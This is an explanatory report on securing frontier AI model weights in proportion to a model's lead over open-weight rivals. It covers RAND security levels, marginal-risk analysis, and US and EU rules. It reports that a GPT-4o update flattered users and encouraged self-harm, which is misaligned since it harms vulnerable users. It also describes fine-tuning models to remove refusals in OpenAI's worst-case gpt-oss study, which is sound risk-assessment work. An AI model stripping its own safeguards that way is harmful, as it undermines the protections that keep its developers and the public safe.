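# Tying the Security of AI Model Weights to a Model's Lead over Rival and Open-Weight Models

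## What does it mean to tie weight security to a model's lead?

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs, so the weights store what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the file has a working copy of the model. Developers therefore have to decide how heavily to guard the file, and some governments now have a say in that decision.

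Tying weight security to a model's lead means protecting the model's weights more strongly the further it is ahead of other models, above all the best one that anybody can download. An alternative is to set a fixed threshold, so that a model needs strong protection if it took more than a certain amount of computing to train or if it can do a certain dangerous thing.

### What a thief gets

Claude is a closed model, which means that its developer, Anthropic, keeps the weights to itself. The public can still use Claude by sending it requests. Every request passes through a system Anthropic oversees, so the company can refuse it or ban the account that sent it.

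An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control how people deal with the helper, while others let people take it home and do what they want with it. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers publish the weights but hold back the training data or the code. It also stresses that nobody can recall a released file. Copies spread, and anyone with one can fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples) until the built-in safeguards stop working.

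Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do roughly what anyone can do with a downloaded open-weight model, including running it without the company watching and removing its refusals. The main difference is that other outsiders don't have the stolen weights.

A thief who steals the weights also avoids nearly all of the cost of developing the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024), cites a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, with a trained model costs less than half a cent. Those models are old now, but the figures show how much more it can cost to train a model than to use it. According to RAND, besides the weights, the thief needs only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture, the structure into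 which the numbers fit. He may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) compares stealing a model's weights with stealing a training method. A thief can use the weights immediately, with no further research. A training method could improve several generations of models, but only for a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

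### RAND's five security levels

Calling protection "strong" means little without naming the attacker. RAND's 2024 report therefore defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the strongest attacker that the defences should withstand.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones who attack everybody at random |
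| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, including states able to run such operations more than 100 times a year |
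| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

Each security level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND's benchmark calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND writes that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attacks its level is meant to stop, but for SL5 it writes only that one could plausibly claim the system stops most of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

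*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to change that. The preliminary draft, from March 2026, describes the SL5 attacker as roughly 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of choosing to. Its measures include a network with no outside connections and a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The cap works because the weights are so large. RAND puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes, and at ten kilobytes a second, a single terabyte would take about three years to copy out.

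RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about caps on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. SL3 is therefore a fairly well-understood set of measures, but SL5 is closer to an aspiration, even though it has a specification.

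Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the main later revision through RAND in July 2026. It keeps the same five levels, renames them WSL1 to WSL5 (for "weight security level"), and adds a parallel scale for research secrets. A company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research secrets at level 2.

Neither RAND report specifies which models belong at which security level. The 2024 report says explicitly that its levels match security measures to the attackers they would probably stop, but do not determine which outcome to aim for. A trigger is the rule for making that choice.

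### The public record of thefts

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had written in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had irreversibly leaked, citing press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. The two statements are compatible if theft doesn't include leaks, in which somebody with legitimate access passes the file on.

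A newer and closer case is Fireworks AI, which helps businesses run AI models. On 9 November 2026 it told customers about a security breach, its second within weeks according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Greig (2026) gives the sequence in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October, and investigators attributed it to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. On 23 October attackers hit an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and a day later they used that access to reach the company's development systems.

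Greig lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among what the attackers accessed. The Russian business outlet Инк, citing the company's statement of 9 November, specifically lists model weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which retells Bloomberg's reporting, mentions partially created models in its account of the earlier breach.

None of these accounts identifies the models. Инк describes Fireworks as a provider of access to open models, so the weights may well have been customers' tuned versions of models that anyone can download. If so, the customers lost something private, but the thieves gained little capability that they couldn't have had for free. The coverage gives no sign that a leading closed model was among the data. The case does show criminals reaching weights through a supplier's supplier, in an ordinary break-in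 rather than a billion-dollar state operation.

Such a thin record offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. People in the field are not reassured either. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important need in AI security.

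### A fixed line or a comparison

Suppose a rule requires SL3 for any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This is an absolute trigger because it depends only on whether the model itself exceeds a fixed number. A developer trains a model called Heron with twice that many operations, but it scores only 50 on a broad test of ability, while an open-weight model that is free on the internet scores 58.

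Under the absolute trigger, Heron needs SL3. A frontier-relative trigger would require SL3 only for a model that beats the best open-weight model. Heron would then need no special security, because a thief could get a better model by downloading the open-weight rival.

Cases like Heron should be common under a compute threshold, because reaching the same performance takes less and less compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace holds, it falls to an eighth in two years, and a developer could match a two-year-old Heron with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. The opposite error is also possible. A new model trained very efficiently could stay under the threshold and still be ahead of every other model, so the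 compute rule would leave out a model that the comparison would cover.

An absolute trigger can also use a fixed level of capability, which avoids the problem of cheap training. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes this approach, covering frontier models that pass capability thresholds the company itself designates. But like the compute threshold, a capability threshold still requires the company to guard Heron when the free rival has passed it too, for example when both models can give a beginner serious help with a pathogen.

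Hardly anyone would insist on securing a model's weights after its developer has made them publicly available. RAND notes that securing particular copies then no longer has any value. A frontier-relative trigger extends this reasoning from the same model to a different model that is at least as good. People can reasonably disagree with this extension, because two models with equal scores may not be equally useful to a particular thief.

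The two kinds of trigger also behave differently over time. Heron's training compute will never change, but its standing against other models changes whenever somebody publishes a better one. A frontier-relative duty can therefore lapse without the developer doing anything. Raising security takes much longer. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the buildings and hardware for SL5 take years of planning, and a company can't add them in a hurry once it needs them.

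### Ahead of which model?

A model's lead depends on the reference model it is compared with. Suppose a second imaginary model, Kestrel, scores 70. The best open-weight model still scores 58, the best model that any company offers to the public scores 74, and a laboratory has an undisclosed model that would score 80 if tested. Kestrel is 12 points ahead, 4 points behind or 10 points behind, depending on which of these three models the rule uses as the reference.

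The best open-weight model is a baseline for what a thief could have without stealing anything. It is also the easiest baseline to check, because anyone can download the model and run the test.

Outsiders can also test the best publicly offered model, at least through its service, but it is a much worse stand-in for the thief's alternatives. The service refuses some requests, and the company monitors use and can close accounts. CBS News describes Anthropic banning accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. A rule that used this model as its reference would exempt Kestrel because it is 4 points behind, even though a thief would gain 12 points over anything he could otherwise run unobserved.

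The best model anywhere is the natural reference for someone worried about which company or country is in front. Thiergart and colleagues argue that as AI companies approach fully automated research, more of their models' value comes from internal work and less from customers, so the strongest model may well be one that the public can't use. That is a problem because outsiders can't measure such a model. Also, barring ties, only one model can be ahead of all the others, so a rule with this reference has to cover models within some distance behind the top if it is to protect more than that one.

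Ordinary usage doesn't make clear which models a lead is measured against. RAND defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. That definition is relative, but it leaves open whether unannounced models count.

Which model is best also depends on the task. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, concedes that its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. According to CBS News, it also claims that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If Moonshot is right, those two closed models lead K3 overall but not in that skill.

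### Points and months

A model's lead can be measured in points or in months. If *s* is Kestrel's score and *R(t)* is the score of the reference model in month *t*, the lead in points is *s − R(t)*. The lead in months is the time until the reference catches up, which is the smallest *m* for which *R(t + m) ≥ s*.

Converting a lead in points into a lead in months requires knowing how fast the reference is improving. If the open-weight frontier, meaning the best score of any open-weight model at a given date, rises by 1.5 points a month, Kestrel's 12-point lead equals eight months. If open-weight developers double their pace, the same lead equals four. Progress is also uneven. The open-weight frontier could stay at 58 for five months and then jump to 71 in an afternoon, overtaking Kestrel, whose lead in points would have looked safe until then.

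Months are easier to interpret, since they give the time for which a stolen copy would offer something that nobody can download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a similar idea for research secrets, defining a secret's "shelf life" as how long it stays valuable before it goes out of date or someone else discovers it independently. But a lead in months is a forecast. People can observe the lag, which is the time that passed between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model matching it. Past lags are an obvious but loose basis for the forecast. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of anywhere from 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

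Lag and remaining lead also start from different dates. If Kestrel's developer finished it three months ago and an open-weight model matches it eight months from now, the lag will be eleven months, but the lead today is eight. A rule that sets protection by the lead in months has to use the remaining lead and keep recalculating it.

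## Why would a thief's gain depend on what anyone can already download?

The remaining lead matters because it limits how much harm a theft can add. Suppose a criminal gang steals Kestrel and uses it to break into company networks. Without Kestrel, the gang would have tried the same break-ins with the best open-weight model, and some would have worked. The theft adds only the break-ins that would otherwise have failed. Eight months later, somebody publishes an open-weight model as good as Kestrel, and from then on the gang could do as much with a free download.

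In general, the harm a theft adds is what the thief can do with the stolen model minus what he could have done with his best alternative. This added harm shrinks as the alternative improves and reaches zero when the alternative catches up. Weight security can prevent only the added harm, so it is worth less when the model's lead is small or about to end.

The argument assumes that equally capable models are equally useful to the thief and that he gains only by using them. It leaves out, for example, the cost of running the model and anything he learns from how the developer built it.

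### From months of lead to dollars of security

Let *S(t)* be the harm that the thief can do in month *t* with the stolen model, and *A(t)* the harm that he could do in the same month with his best alternative. If the alternative catches up after *m* months, the theft adds a total harm *G*:

*G = [S(1) − A(1)] + [S(2) − A(2)] + … + [S(m) − A(m)]*

Now suppose a security upgrade would cut the chance of theft from *p₁* to *p₂*. On average it prevents *(p₁ − p₂) × G* of harm, so it is worth its cost *C* if

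*(p₁ − p₂) × G > C*

Suppose a thief with Kestrel could do $2 billion more harm a month than with the open-weight alternative, and a security upgrade would cut the chance of theft from 10% to 4%. With three months of lead left, *G* is $6 billion, and the upgrade is worth 6% of that, or $360 million. With one month left, *G* is $2 billion and the upgrade is worth $120 million. If the upgrade costs $200 million, the developer should buy it with three months left but not with one.

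This calculation keeps the extra harm at $2 billion a month until the alternative catches up, as if a single new release closed the whole gap. If open-weight developers close it steadily, the upgrade is worth less:

| Remaining lead | Value if one release closes the gap | Value if the gap closes steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | $360 million | $180 million |
| One month | $120 million | $20 million |

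With steady progress, the extra harm starts at $2 billion a month and falls evenly to zero over three months, so *G* is only $3 billion. When one month is left, the extra harm has fallen to about $0.67 billion a month and *G* to about $0.33 billion. *G* is then a ninth of its starting value, although a third of the lead remains, because the thief's advantage is smaller as well as shorter.

An upgrade also takes time to install. If the developer orders it with three months of lead left and the work takes two months, it protects the model for only the last month of that lead. But a secure building can also protect later models. A developer that releases a new model every three months, each with a three-month lead, would protect eight models in two years. If the same chances of theft apply to each, the upgrade is worth about $2.9 billion.

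The developer pays *C*, but other people may bear much of *G*. A company that counts only its own losses could therefore spend too little on security, which is one reason for a government to set a rule.

### A small lead can still be a dangerous one

*G* measures harm, which doesn't rise evenly with benchmark scores. Suppose a model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen only if it scores at least 69. A closed model that scores 70 leads an open-weight model at 68 by 2 points, but only the closed one can give that help. Another closed model, which scores 60, leads the best open-weight model by 12 points, but neither can help the beginner. For this kind of harm, stealing the model with the 2-point lead is much worse.

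Even a month's lead can matter in such a case. An epidemic that starts during that month doesn't end when the open-weight model catches up, so *S(t)* has to include all the harm that begins in month *t*, however long it goes on.

Conversely, if the closed model scores 80 and the open-weight model 72, the beginner can already get help from the free one. Stealing the closed model would then add little to this danger, although its 8 extra points could matter for another.

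### Different thieves have different alternatives

For a criminal group, the best alternative to Kestrel is probably the open-weight frontier, at 58 points. A state may have its own models. If its best model scores 66, the state gains 4 points from stealing Kestrel, compared with 12 for the criminals. If its best model scores 75, the state gains nothing in overall ability. But a state with laboratories and thousands of trained hackers might do more damage with 4 more points than a gang could with 12, so a smaller gain in capability can still mean a larger *G*.

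In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers who assess misuse routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated. He proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A description of someone who steals model weights would also need to include the models they already have.

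The thief may also pass the model on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explains that ordinary users of open-weight models don't need the skill to remove safeguards, because a professional team can do it and publish the altered version. Thieves could do the same with stolen weights. If a state steals Kestrel and publishes it, everyone whose best option scored 58 now has a model that scores 70. *G* then has to include the harm that all of them can do, even if the state gained nothing.

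Open-weight models are also a more dependable alternative to stolen weights than online services are. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, in the same way. So once an open-weight model has caught up with Kestrel, thieves will always have that model as an alternative.

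### The idea of marginal risk

Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do. The idea entered AI policy through a debate about publishing weights, not stealing them. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, traces it to a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others, who wanted readers to judge open models by how much risk they add beyond that of closed models or older technology.

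Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure with six steps:

1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
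6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. On biological weapons, for example, they noted that open models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the same information is on the internet. They concluded that none of the six studies could by itself show an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong.

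Using this procedure, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but a fine-tuned open model let even unskilled people produce them easily. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too.

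That low estimate depended on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, Zhang cited early polling of experts that suggests the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term. An estimate of marginal risk can therefore go out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

The US government took up the idea in July 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report sets three conditions for calling a risk marginal. The risk must be different from that of similar models with closed weights. It must be greater than the risk from other technology and from AI models outside the report's definition, such as much smaller ones. And it must come from future open-weight models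 "over and above" those already released. The last condition makes existing open-weight models the baseline. NTIA included it because restrictions work best on models that developers haven't yet published.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It advised the government to keep measuring how far open models lag behind the leading closed ones. It also warned that distributing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

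In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus", formed since the previous May, that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk, meaning the risk added relative to closed models or existing technology. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define the term more broadly, as the risk that a release adds beyond "existing models or other technologies". People who accept this method can still disagree widely about the results. Zhang points out that a comparison needs a shared baseline, which researchers often struggle to establish.

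The choice of baseline can change the answer. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standard checks for those at the same level and lighter checks for those well below. In Kestrel's world, the best public closed model scores 74 points and the best open-weight model 58. A new open-weight model that scored 64 would be well below the best closed model, so it would qualify for lighter checks. But it would give everybody a model that scores 6 points higher than any they could previously run unobserved.

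Unlike publication, which gives everyone the weights at once, theft gives them to the thief first. Publication also has benefits, such as wider research and more competition, that can outweigh a small marginal risk. Theft brings few of these benefits unless the thief publishes the model. So even a risk small enough to accept when publishing a model could be worth preventing through security, if the security is cheap.

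### OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with its rivals

OpenAI made one of the most detailed comparisons of this kind before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with existing models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Playing this attacker, they first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained it further in each field. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on questions and laboratory protocols, some of which contained errors that another OpenAI model had inserted on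 purpose. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles like those in security competitions.

The comparison included OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals. They treated its results as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the public service by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

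| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how relevant to biological threats | About equal to Kimi K2 | 1 point better |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Written questions on the stages of making a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Clearly better | Worse |
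| Four biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | About equal |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | No comparison | Worse |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No comparison | Both scored zero without hints |

The difference between gpt-oss and o3 on practical know-how is tiny. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss 1 point ahead, while Zhang, citing the same study, puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind.

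Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download, without significantly advancing the frontier. They write that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. The decision also involved an absolute threshold, the "High" level in OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives beginners meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall. So the company could argue both that similar models were already available and that this one wasn't dangerous enough to withhold.

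OpenAI was assessing its own product, although SecureBio took part in some of the testing. The comparison was also uneven because the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' worst-case capabilities. The mismatch probably made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was, which counted against publishing it. Measuring leads this way for a security rule would exaggerate them.

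Other weaknesses could have led the study to underestimate the danger. The training data was fairly small, the tools were basic and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. Wallace and colleagues also compared only test scores, but a model that is easier to fine-tune or makes fewer things up could be more useful to an attacker than another model with the same score.

The results give a rough idea of what a thief would have gained from o3's weights in the summer of 2025. On SecureBio's tests, o3 was a few points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 but about equal to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. By publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI removed most of o3's advantage to a thief on those tests, though o3 stayed ahead on the hacking puzzles. This applies only to a thief who could fine-tune gpt-oss as well as OpenAI's researchers did, or get a copy from someone who had. A thief who could do neither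 would have gained more from o3 because his alternatives were weaker.

### When small margins add up

Suppose each new open-weight model makes 10% more harm possible than the best one before it. A developer that compares each release only with the best model already available can call every release acceptable, because people could already do nearly as much harm. After ten releases, the possible harm is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) what it was at the start, even though nobody decided to accept an increase that large.

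The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that small increases can add up to a large one, and people who use the method accept this. Wallace and colleagues urge open-weight developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could push the frontier to high or critical levels without any single big jump. Tse and colleagues, citing Bengio and colleagues, also warn that small increases can compound even when each release looks acceptable.

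The objection seems weaker for theft, because a gang that keeps Kestrel to itself doesn't raise the open-weight frontier and so doesn't make the next theft look less serious. But when a developer publishes a model because it adds only 10%, closed models lose some of their lead, and a frontier-relative rule lets their developers relax security against theft. After ten such releases, the rule could allow light security for models more than twice as dangerous as those it originally protected.

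A supporter of the rule can answer that strong security would prevent little by then, since thieves could download something just as good. That is true of each theft taken separately. But the supporter is taking the ten releases as given, when developers chose to make them and may have used the same marginal reasoning in deciding to.

A fixed baseline date would make successive increases add up. Developers would compare every new model with the best open-weight model of, for example, 1 January 2026, even if better ones had come out since. If the limit is 50% above that baseline, the fourth release is within the limit at 46% and the fifth exceeds it at 61%. But an old baseline overstates what a thief gains. A thief who steals the fifth model before its release can already download the fourth, so he gains only 10%, not the 61% measured from the baseline. Moving the date forward fixes this,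 but the increases then start adding up from zero again.

Another reply is to set an absolute ceiling, a level of capability above which the comparison with other models no longer matters. Tse and colleagues combine a ceiling with the marginal approach. They want developers to suspend a release if the model crosses fixed "red lines", for example in biology or hacking, and to review periodically whether cumulative growth in capability calls for a different threshold. A security rule could likewise use the comparison below the ceiling and require strong protection for every model above it.

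A ceiling on publication stops the accumulation directly by keeping open-weight models below the dangerous level. It works only while every capable developer in every country respects it. Once somebody publishes a model above the ceiling, a security rule with the same ceiling runs into the problem of Heron, and developers have to pay for strong protection of models even though thieves can download equally capable ones for free.

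## Which laws and government rules use other models as the yardstick?

In January 2025, the US government wrote export controls for model weights. It based them on a fixed amount of training compute but exempted closed models that open-weight models had caught up with. Six months later, a European code of practice for AI developers included an exemption with the same purpose but a different test. The US government never enforced its version and repealed it in November 2026.

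### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered exports of advanced chips and model weights. It created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporting these weights required a licence, which the government would refuse by default for most countries.

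A large exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. If they took specified security measures, they could receive the weights without a licence almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applied to weights that foreign developers had trained abroad on chips subject to US export law.

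This was an export rule, so it didn't set a general standard for guarding weights. A developer that kept its weights in the United States needed no licence and could sell access over the internet to customers abroad. But when weights left the country, their classification determined whether the recipient needed a licence or special security.

Even the fixed figure of 10^26 rested partly on a comparison with other models. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that models trained with less compute were already stored worldwide and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve nothing. The bureau used compute as a stand-in for capability and promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

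The rule did not restrict open-weight models. At the time, the government knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that for the moment the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks.

### A threshold that could rise but not fall

The exemption for closed models was in a note to the 4E091 entry. Applying it took three steps:

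1. Find the most advanced published model, using a combined score on widely used benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to train a model that capable.
3. Compare this number with the operations used to train the closed model. If the closed model used fewer, 4E091 doesn't cover it.

Let *N(t)* be the estimate from step 2 on date *t*. A closed model then needed a licence only if its training compute was at least

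*T(t) = max(10^26, N(t))*

If matching the best published model takes 5 × 10^25 operations, the threshold stays at 10^26. If somebody publishes a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold rises to that number, and the rule no longer covers closed models trained with less. The exemption was meant for when open-weight developers caught up. It probably made no difference at first, because the government knew of no open-weight model above 10^26.

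The note also provided that the estimate "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Without this condition, a model that no longer needed a licence could need one again after someone published a way to train with less compute. The condition gave companies certainty, but it also left a gap in coverage. Suppose an open-weight model raises the threshold to 3 × 10^26 operations, and better methods later make it possible to match that model with only 10^26. This takes about thirteen months if the compute needed halves every eight months. A developer that uses the better methods and 2 × 10^26 operations could then build a model well ahead of every open-weight one, and its weights would still need no licence.

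The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the exemption with the argument about the thief's best alternative. It wrote that because everyone could get the best open-weight model, anyone planning to threaten US security "will have no incentive to divert the model weights of less powerful closed models". The government also wanted to reduce the economic burden on developers of closed models.

But this reason doesn't quite fit the test, because it concerns closed models that are less powerful than the best open-weight model, while the binding note compares amounts of compute. The two comparisons can give different results when one developer trains more efficiently than another.

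The same rule also used a lead measured in months to limit chips. Approved foreign companies could install chips up to a quota in each country. The government set the quotas to allow computing clusters about 12 months behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. The quotas grew eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. Unlike the threshold for weights, which depended on what developers actually published, the quotas were fixed numbers based on a forecast. If the leading developers had built faster than expected, the gap would have been more than 12 months.

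### Models built on open weights

A company can download an open-weight model, train it further and keep the new weights private. Under the Diffusion Rule, 4E091 did not cover such a model unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a larger total, whichever was higher.

Summaries of the rule give different figures, and some give 10^25 operations or 10 percent. The binding text is the note that amends the regulations, published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It gives 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent, which are consistent because 25 percent of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25. The introduction published with it also gives 25 percent, but gives 2 × 10^25 operations. Some of the confusion may come from an advance copy that the government put online. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence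 Diffusion* warned that the Federal Register version would prevail if the two differed.

It is less clear what the 25 percent is a share of. The text refers to the training operations "defined in Note 2", but the entry has two notes numbered 2. One contains the moving threshold and the other explains how to count a model's training operations. If the percentage refers to the threshold, the allowance grows as open-weight models improve. With the threshold at 4 × 10^26 operations, a company could then privately add up to 10^26 operations to a downloaded model without needing an export licence for the result.

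The entry's ten percent figure concerns training data generated by another model. Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, can pass on some of the larger model's abilities for much less compute. A developer could otherwise have used distillation to stay below 10^26 operations. So if more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the company had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. It also had to add the operations spent training the other model, unless that model was open-weight.

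### How a company classified its own model

A company could find out whether the exemption covered its model by asking the Bureau of Industry and Security for a ruling or by classifying the model itself. To classify it, the company had to rely on the Bureau's published guidance or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that studied and tested AI models. The rule didn't guarantee that such opinions would exist.

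This division of labour was sensible because the company knew how much compute it had used, and the government could test the open-weight models. Nobody had to test the closed model. Developers set a compute budget in advance, so the company could also work out whether the rule covered its model before training began. But the government had to keep its estimate up to date, or companies would have had to ask for a ruling each time.

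### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The department called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

The announcement didn't repeal the Diffusion Rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the blanket decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury therefore advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because the time limit for bringing export cases is five years.

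The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is mainly about chips, including those that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries' data centres. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also removes the 4E091 control on weights and the related control on weights trained abroad. 4E091 no longer applies to any model, even one far ahead of the best open-weight models.

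The repeal is poor evidence about whether the exemption would have worked. The department rejected the whole Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips, and it had never enforced the controls on weights.

### The exemption in the EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the chapter on safety and security.

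Under Commitment 6 of that chapter, companies that sign promise to protect their models, and the buildings and machines that hold them, well enough to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised release acceptable. The promise covers the model's whole life, until its weights are publicly downloadable or the company has securely deleted them. But the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights the public can download.

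In the summer of 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes Commitment 6, and Meta refused to sign. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the Commission can use its enforcement powers, such as demanding information, obtaining access to a model or ordering its recall. These powers enforce the Act, so they also apply to companies that haven't signed the code.

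The exemption for models less capable than an open-weight one appears only in the code, not in the Act's own cybersecurity duty. A company that hasn't signed the code would have to persuade the Commission that weak security is adequate for such a model, though it could cite the code as support.

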